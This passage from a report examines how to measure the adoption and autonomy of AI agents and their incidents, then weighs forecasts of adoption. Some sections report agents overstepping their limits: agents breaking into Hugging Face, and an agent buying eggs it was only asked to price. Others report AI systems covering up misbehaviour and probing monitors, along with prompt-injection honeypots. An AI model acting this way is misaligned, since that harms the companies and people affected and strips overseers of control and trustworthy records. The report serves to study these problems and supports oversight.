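*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), by the same team, found these marks in 72% of 12,794 projects created after late August 2025, compared with 26% of about 128,000 older ones. The team checked both groups in April 2026, so the figures compare new and older projects at one point in time and don't show how fast use grew. Many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, and developers of such tools are especially likely to use agents. The sample includes only projects with at least 100 saved changes, 5,000 lines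 of code and some following on GitHub.

The true rates could be higher. Robbes and colleagues found no change credited to an agent in 27% of the new projects that had files for one. Either nobody had used the agent for the main code, or its work was unlabeled. Some agents have a setting that controls whether their work is credited to them. Stein used similar marks and checked them against a commercial detector of AI-written text. The marks appeared in only 24 of the 85 projects whose documentation the detector flagged as AI-written, although some of those developers may have used a chatbot for the documentation and no agent for the code.

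The marks change quickly, so Robbes and colleagues keep a public list that other researchers can update. Their original study, *Agentic Much?* (2026), also has public code and data, which makes it one of the easiest measurements for outsiders to repeat. Anyone repeating it should apply the latest list to old copies of the projects as well as current ones, because otherwise a longer list of marks would look like growth in the use of agents.

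Public code could also provide evidence about how much autonomy developers give agents. Some configuration files record which actions an agent may take without asking, so researchers could track how many projects let agents run commands or use the internet freely. This evidence would cover only public projects, so it wouldn't show what developers allow at work.

### Web traffic and decoys

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, publishes daily figures on visits by AI bots. The figures count requests rather than agents, and one agent might make hundreds of requests to compare flights while another sends a large payment with two. Many of these bots only collect pages for search engines or model training. An agent that operates the user's own browser can look just like the user. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index do not disclose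 by default that they are AI.

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so any visitor is suspicious. In October 2024, the research group Palisade put servers online that looked easy to hack. It hid instructions in their text that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack script would not, and timed the replies to rule out humans. By spring 2025, Palisade had recorded more than 11 million attempts to get in. Eight looked like the work of AI agents, and Palisade could confirm two of those.

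Those numbers are much too old to show how common such attacks are now, but decoys are still useful. In 2026, Symantec used one to capture the instructions of an agent built to take up to 100,000 actions without approval. But Palisade's test depends on prompt injection, which newer models resist better. A decoy that relied on the same hidden text for years could record fewer agents even as attacks increased.

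### Could agents carry identification?

Measuring use would be easier if agents identified themselves. Suppose the joinery firm's agent orders oak from a supplier's website. Four proposals would give the supplier, or an investigator, different information about it:

- An agent identifier is a number or name attached to the agent, perhaps with details of its owner and the model it runs on.
- A registry is a directory where the supplier could look up the identifier and find someone to contact.
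- A signed web request includes a cryptographic signature, which lets the supplier check who sent it.
- A shared activity log records the agent's actions in a form that more than one organisation can inspect.

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). In *IDs for AI Systems*, published the same year, they argued that an identifier could help an investigator work out whom to question after an incident.

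Signed requests have made the most practical progress. In May 2025, Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, in which the company that runs an agent publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public one. An impostor can copy the agent's name but cannot produce a valid signature without the private key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since July 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group that year and was still drafting the standard in early 2026.

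Registries and shared logs are less advanced. The official registry for the Model Context Protocol opened as a preview in September 2025, but it lists tools rather than the agents that use them. Microsoft and others sell systems that give each agent inside a company its own identity, but outside suppliers can't necessarily verify that identity. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on standards for agents, including how to identify and authorise them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is planning a framework for agents in finance. Companies still don't share most of their logs.

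The main objection is privacy. If the joinery owner used one agent with a permanent identifier to order timber, book a medical appointment and look for a new job, the websites could combine their records and learn a lot about her. A shared log could reveal even more, because it might contain her requests. A signature that identifies only the product, such as ChatGPT, avoids much of this risk, but it makes it impossible to count separate users or to tell one misbehaving agent from millions of others. A compromise would be to give each agent a different identifier on each website and let only the provider connect them, and only under a court order. Customers would then have to trust the provider to protect the sensitive records it held.

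Evasion is a harder problem for security. A criminal who runs a downloaded model has no reason to register it, and a thief with a stolen key could sign requests in someone else's name. Even honest users may disguise their agents as ordinary browsers if websites block identified agents or charge them more. A company that decides which agents count as verified would also gain considerable power over who can use the web.

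Identifiers are therefore more useful for counting legitimate agents and tracing accidents than for finding attackers. Introducing them would also distort the traffic figures. If several large providers started signing requests in the same month, identifiable agent traffic would jump even if agent use had not grown.

### Public databases and company disclosure

Most public incident databases depend on news reports. The best known are the AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit a case, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* reports that the OECD's count rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025. It also mentions an agent that bought eggs for someone who had only asked it to check the price.

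A rise in incidents recorded in a database like this could mean more failures, more use or more interest from journalists. The databases also include deepfakes, chatbots and other systems that are not agents. According to slides published by NIST, most harmful AI incidents go unreported. Near misses are especially likely to be missing, because a payment that someone stopped in time rarely makes the news. Aviation has formal systems for reporting both accidents and near misses, which investigators use to find patterns before they lead to deaths.

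In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) propose using open-source intelligence, which means systematically searching publicly available information, to find incidents of scheming. They define scheming as an AI system's covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and point out that laboratory tests may show behaviour that never occurs in real use. Their approach could detect incidents sooner than formal reports would, but it depends on someone noticing the behaviour and making it public, which is less likely when an agent hides what it did.

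Company disclosures contain much more detail, but each company decides what to release. The affected organisation can provide a second account. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in at its company on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. If the agents had attacked a small firm with no security staff, the public might have had to rely on OpenAI's account alone.

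A company also has to detect an incident before it can disclose it. In March 2026, METR found new weaknesses in the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic, and in October it found new weaknesses in those inside OpenAI. That month it also warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended protecting the tools that record their actions as carefully as any other critical security system. A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean that agents are behaving better or that they are hiding more.

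### Legal duties to report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define in the same way. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

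*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in may not qualify for mandatory reporting. It happened during a test of hacking ability, but OpenAI had not designed that test to make agents attack a real company. It is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI. A break-in with limited financial damage and no injuries also may not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR's later findings do not settle whether there was deception, because the automated check that the agents tried to fool did not exist.

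These laws could miss incidents worth learning from, and a report may contain little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena recommend including unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was hurt. They also want regulators to have the power to investigate, and suggest reducing the burden by letting companies submit some reports periodically, in anonymous and combined form. Wider reporting would produce more false alarms, but a regulator could ask for a short notice first and request details only in serious cases.

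The state laws apply to companies that develop advanced models, not to the far larger number of businesses that use them. If the joinery firm's agent emptied the firm's bank account, nobody would have to report it under these laws. The European Union's AI Act likewise requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran has introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

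### METR's call for independent investigations

In July 2026, METR called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish what the agents did, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. METR also wants them to look for the cause in the model's training and check whether the company's planned fix would address it.

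A full investigation would require a great deal of access. Researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that one could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts sooner.

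METR had much less access than this when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and it needed OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams quotes experts who say that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. Companies would legitimately worry about their trade secrets, but investigators could keep these secrets confidential and still publish the cause of an incident.

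### What the incident surveys measure

Surveys can reach companies that would never report an incident publicly. Three recent ones give headline rates from 47% to 65%:

| Survey | Respondents | When | Result for the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | September and November 2025 | 47% had a security incident involving an agent |
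| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | 65% had at least one agent-related incident |
| Salt Labs | More than 380 security and technology professionals | Published in the second half of 2026 | 49.8% confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action |

The Cloud Security Alliance reported the survey for Token Security in a press release (2026) and the one for Zenity in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* gives the size of the Salt Labs sample. Token Security and Zenity sell security for agents, and each paid for its survey and helped write the questions. Salt Security also sells products that address the problems it reports.

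None of these figures measures incidents per action, so a company that had one incident in ten million actions counts the same as one that had fifty in a thousand. Suppose each action has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing an incident. A firm whose agents take 10,000 actions a year has about a 1% chance of at least one incident, and a firm whose agents take a million has a 63% chance. If the larger firm doubles its use to two million actions, its chance rises to 86%, even though its agents are as safe as before. A survey of such firms would show incidents becoming more common because the firms were using agents more.

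Incident rates also depend on how a survey defines an incident. The Cloud Security Alliance conducted two surveys only a few months apart, and their rates differ by 18 percentage points. Different questions or respondents are a more likely explanation than agents becoming so much more dangerous in that time, and the gap is too large to be chance if the samples were random. In the survey for Token Security, nobody reported an incident without material business impact, which suggests that respondents left out harmless mistakes. Salt Labs, by contrast, included actions that people only suspected.

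Many respondents may also not know the answer. Salt Security found that only 12.5% could consistently trace everything their agents did from the first instruction to the outcome, and that 64.5% would need hours or days to reconstruct one agent's actions from the day before. A company with poor records could miss real incidents or blame an agent for something a person did. Better records could raise the reported rate even if the agents' behaviour did not change.

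Marketing can exaggerate the figures further. In the survey for Zenity, 53% said agents had exceeded their permissions, and only 8% said their agents never did. Zenity's co-founder described such violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", but not answering "never" doesn't mean that violations are routine.

### A worked example with denominators

The best published data on individual actions, Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls, also needs careful handling. In that sample, 0.8% of calls (about 7,990) appeared irreversible, and about 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic did not publish how many irreversible calls had no human in the loop, which is the figure that matters most for security.

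Based on the published percentages, anywhere from zero to all 7,990 of the irreversible calls could have had no human involvement. The range is this wide because about 729,000 calls had some human involvement and about 270,000 had none, so either group could contain every irreversible call. If irreversibility and human involvement were independent, 27% of the irreversible calls, or about 2,160, would have had no human involvement.

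The figure of 2,160 assumes independence, and the true number could be lower or higher. Developers often require approval for risky steps such as payments, which would lower it. But companies also automate routine messages so that nobody has to send them, and a sent email is irreversible. This would raise the number, and Anthropic found a group of agents that sent meeting reminders with a high average autonomy score of 7.6 out of 10. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the combined figure, though that figure would still depend on a model's imperfect classifications.

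The share of calls that are irreversible can also understate the risk of a whole task. If every task took forty calls, as the joinery firm's did, and no task had more than one irreversible call, then a 0.8% share of calls would mean that 32% of tasks included one. The share of tasks is more useful to someone deciding whether to let an agent work alone, because people hand over whole tasks.

### Five indicators to publish every quarter

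Tracking a few figures with stable definitions would be more useful than running another large survey with new questions. The table lists a proposed figure for each of five subjects, alongside the closest one available now.

| Subject | Quarterly indicator | Source | Closest figure now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Share of firms in which an agent changed something in a business system in the past two weeks, by size of firm | One added question in the US Census Bureau's survey, and its equivalents elsewhere | 25.0% of US firms used AI of any kind in late October 2026 |
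| Autonomy | Share of agent tasks in which no person approved anything between the instruction and the result | Telemetry from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other providers, with one shared definition | 27% of Anthropic's sampled tool calls showed no human involvement |
| Stakes | Share of agent tasks with an irreversible action that no person approved | The same telemetry, with Stein's count of public payment tools as an outside check | Between 0% and 0.8% of Anthropic's sampled calls |
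| Safeguards | Share of leading agent products with a documented way to stop them | The AI Agent Index, updated four times a year | 20 of 30 products at the end of 2025 |
| Incidents | Serious incidents and near misses per million agent tasks, by severity | Confidential company reports, which a regulator would check and combine | None; surveys give only the share of organisations affected |

The Census Bureau could add its question most easily, since it already surveys businesses every two weeks. The incident rate would be the hardest to produce, because companies would have to agree on what counts as a task and disclose how many their agents perform. A regulator could publish only the combined total, which would protect individual companies but hide a bad record at any one of them. It should also publish how many companies report and how thoroughly they monitor their agents, so that readers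 can tell a rise in incidents from an improvement in detection. When a definition changes, the publisher should report figures under both the old and new definitions for at least two quarters.

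## What can current trends tell us about future adoption?

Current trends are a fair guide to adoption over the next few months, but they don't help much in predicting where it will level off. New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once most people who want them have them. Early adoption looks much the same whether a third of firms or nearly all of them end up using agents.

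### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If it starts at N₀ and doubles every T months, its size after t months is:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Rearranging the formula gives the doubling time from any two measurements:

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N(t)/N₀)

Stein's count of public agent tools rose from 4,888 to about 177,000 in the 13 months to February 2026, a 36-fold increase that amounts to doubling about every 2.5 months.

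At that rate, there would be 6.4 million tools by March 2027, 230 million by April 2028 and 8.5 billion by May 2029, roughly one for every person on Earth. But part of the early growth came from developers connecting years of existing software to the Model Context Protocol, which was new. That source of growth will run out once they have connected most of it.

Even a correct forecast of how many tools developers will publish would not show how many users those tools will have. One developer can publish fifty tools that nobody installs, and a thousand firms can use the same browser tool. If agents come to rely on a few general-purpose tools, developers could publish fewer new ones even as use keeps growing.

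### The S-shaped curve

Adoption can't grow exponentially forever, because it runs out of people. The usual alternative is the logistic curve, which starts out almost exponential and flattens as it approaches a ceiling, K:

A(t) = K / (1 + ((K − A₀)/A₀) × e^(−rt))

Here A₀ is the share of firms that have adopted at the start, and r sets the speed. Growth is fastest when adoption reaches half the ceiling.

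Suppose adoption goes from 5% to 10% of firms in a year. On a logistic curve, the ratio of adopters to firms that have yet to adopt, A/(K − A), multiplies by the same factor every year. With a ceiling of 100%, the ratio rises from 5/95 to 10/90, a factor of 2.11. With a ceiling of 30%, it rises from 5/25 to 10/20, a factor of 2.5. Repeating those factors gives very different futures:

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, 100% ceiling | Logistic, 30% ceiling |
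|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 40% | 33% | 23% |
| 4 | 80% | 51% | 27% |
| 5 | 160% (impossible) | 69% | 29% |

In year 2, the two logistic curves are only about two percentage points apart, and rewording a survey question can easily shift a result by more than that. By year 5, they are 40 points apart. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve to data on AI ability. When the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in them can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

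The maximum level of adoption can also change. Firms that have no use for agents today might find them worthwhile if a more reliable model became available, and others might give theirs up after a series of thefts.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts for driverless cars were badly wrong about timing. In 2016, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, wrote that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. The same year, Ford said it would have a driverless car in a commercial ride service in 2021. Neither happened, and Ford gave up on its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would "for sure" have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla's first paid service opened in June 2025 with a handful of cars and an employee in each.

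All three forecasters had a commercial interest in what they predicted, which is a reason to discount similar forecasts about agents. They were right about the direction, since Waymo now provides hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week, but even Waymo looks likely to fall well short of its target of a million a week by the end of 2026.

The best-known forecast for agents reaches its deadline this month. In August 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include "task-specific AI agents" by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. The share would have to double at least three times in 16 months. There seems to be no public count of enterprise applications to check this against. Gartner also reported that 17% of organisations had deployed agents by May 2026, but that figure can't test the forecast, because a company can buy software that includes an agent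 and never switch it on.

Software companies could also make the forecast look correct by relabelling AI assistants as agents. Gartner expected nearly all enterprise applications to have assistants by the end of 2025. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Agentic AI Set to Reshape 40% of Enterprise Applications by 2026*, a Gartner analyst warned that many organisations confuse these assistants, which depend on human input, with agents, and called this "agentwashing".

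Two other Gartner forecasts seem to predict a decline. In 2025, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, partly because of high costs, according to Exame's *40% das empresas podem desativar agentes de IA até 2027* (2026). In a newer forecast, Gartner said that by 2027, 40% of companies may withdraw autonomous agents or reduce their autonomy because of governance failures discovered after launch.

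Both forecasts could come true even as agents spread rapidly. A company that starts ten projects and cancels four still has six. Gartner itself expects the average Fortune 500 company to have more than 150,000 agents by 2028. The newer forecast may also be easy to meet, since most organisations in Sinch's survey had already withdrawn a customer-facing agent, though not always for governance reasons.

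Some forecasts of AI's abilities have been too cautious. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up in AI progress of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was about two times. People who follow AI closely can underestimate what models will do, although forecasts of how quickly people would adopt a technology have often been too optimistic.

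### Growing ability

The most widely cited measure of ability is METR's time horizon. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task, measured in expert time, that a model would complete with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months. By early 2026, it was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every three to four months, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

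By May 2026, the best models were too capable for the test, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

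Growth may still slow. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that it would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending. The November results don't settle this, because growth at a slower but steady rate would also be exponential.

The relevance of these results to adoption depends largely on how well they carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with records of real work inside two AI companies. Agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from the benchmark gave task lengths 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

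Some of that gap comes from how METR measures task length. Its human testers are new to each problem, and a specialist might finish up to ten times faster, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company. Staff may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But the gap is more than thirtyfold, so the tenfold difference can't explain all of it.

The length of task that agents can handle also depends heavily on the success rate required. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks, but at an 80% success rate they could handle only 16-minute tasks. A programmer can use an agent that fails half the time if she can easily spot the failures, but the joinery owner couldn't let such an agent pay her suppliers.

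### Prices, competition and cost

Falling prices make agents worth using for smaller jobs. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Total spending can still rise because people give cheaper agents more to do. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up 62% in a month.

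Few ordinary businesses could justify that. In a Gartner survey of 2,002 technology executives, 51% expected AI to raise the total cost of owning their technology, and only 13% said their enterprise had gained significant value from AI so far, according to IT-Online's *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (2026). An agent's cost is also hard to budget for because it depends on how many steps the agent takes.

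Another Gartner survey found that 85% of respondents planned to increase spending, although only 3% of organisations had achieved the cost savings they wanted, according to ITPro's *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’*. A plausible explanation is that companies fear falling behind competitors. That fear could keep adoption growing for some time even if companies see little benefit, but it would also make adoption more likely to fall if budgets tightened.

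Liability also slows adoption. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The sum was small, but a company whose agent signs contracts or approves loans could face much larger claims. Clear rules, even strict ones, might speed up adoption because companies and insurers could then estimate the cost of a mistake.

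### Do institutions set the pace?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than the speed at which the technology improves. The authors still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

Their main example is medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks, so better models alone would not bring cures to patients at the same speed. They treat this delay as the starting point for analysis, since regulators might be able to speed up testing without making it less safe. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an earlier essay by two of them, argued that technologies are adopted more slowly than they are invented, with a lag of decades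 where safety is critical.

They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. METR's results on judgement support the same conclusion.

Survey evidence fits the argument fairly well. In Gartner's survey, only 4% of technology executives had explicit plans to redesign jobs around people working with agents. Agents have also spread fastest in software, where a programmer can start using one without reorganising a department.

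But companies can become more dependent on agents without deciding to. When Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code, replacing permission prompts, many users' agents immediately became more autonomous, and no institution had to change first. Employees also connect agents to their work accounts without telling anyone. Institutions seem to have more control over official, high-stakes uses than over these less visible ones, which are also harder to secure.

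Slow adoption of self-driving cars can be a sensible response to their failures. California, for example, banned Waymo from freeways in November after its cars drove into a construction zone. It is therefore only partly fair for Kapoor and colleagues, who consider self-driving cars safer than human drivers, to cite resistance to the cars as a case of people defending the status quo.

### The case for faster change

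The opposing argument is that AI is starting to speed up its own development, so trends from the past few years will underestimate what comes next. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that number. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

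Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The cause is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that rising spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks AI will be able to do all AI research considerably sooner than he had believed. He became only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, because researchers may run short of computing power for experiments even if they have unlimited AI labour. Sustained acceleration requires each improvement in AI to yield enough extra research to produce a further, faster improvement.

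Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks progress is several months ahead of that scenario. Naam, by contrast, calculates that the original version of *AI 2027* overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by more than a hundredfold. Mowshowitz is measuring how fast research is accelerating, while Naam is measuring how much work agents can reliably finish.

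Faster research would not necessarily lead to faster adoption. Even with a much better model, the joinery owner still wouldn't know who is liable for a wrong payment. But such a model could take over some of the organisational work, such as learning a firm's procedures, setting up its own connections and checking its results. If agents became that capable, the past speed of organisational change would be a much weaker guide to future adoption.

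### What to watch by the end of 2028

In McKinsey's annual survey, the share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in the year to mid-2026. A logistic curve through those points reaches 55% in mid-2027 and 68% in mid-2028 if the ceiling is 100%, but 47% and then 49% if the ceiling is 50%. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%, and another flat year or two there would favour the view that institutions determine how fast agents are adopted.

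Comparing adoption with reorganisation would be even more informative. If most companies report significant value from agents while the share planning to redesign jobs stays near 4%, Kapoor and colleagues are probably wrong about what was holding adoption back. If models keep improving but only the companies that reorganise see much benefit, they are probably right.

Records of real work would test the case for faster change. If the 16-minute tasks at OpenAI doubled in length every four months, they would reach about 17 hours by October 2028. A length below two hours by then would mean they had doubled no faster than every eight months. Progress on judgement matters too, and a good early sign of it would be METR's staff choosing to use a test designed by an AI model.

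A slowdown in adoption would not by itself be evidence for either side. Cruise lost its driverless permit after a single crash and a dispute over what it had told regulators. One serious failure by a widely used agent could likewise set adoption back by years, even if the models were capable and companies were ready to use them.
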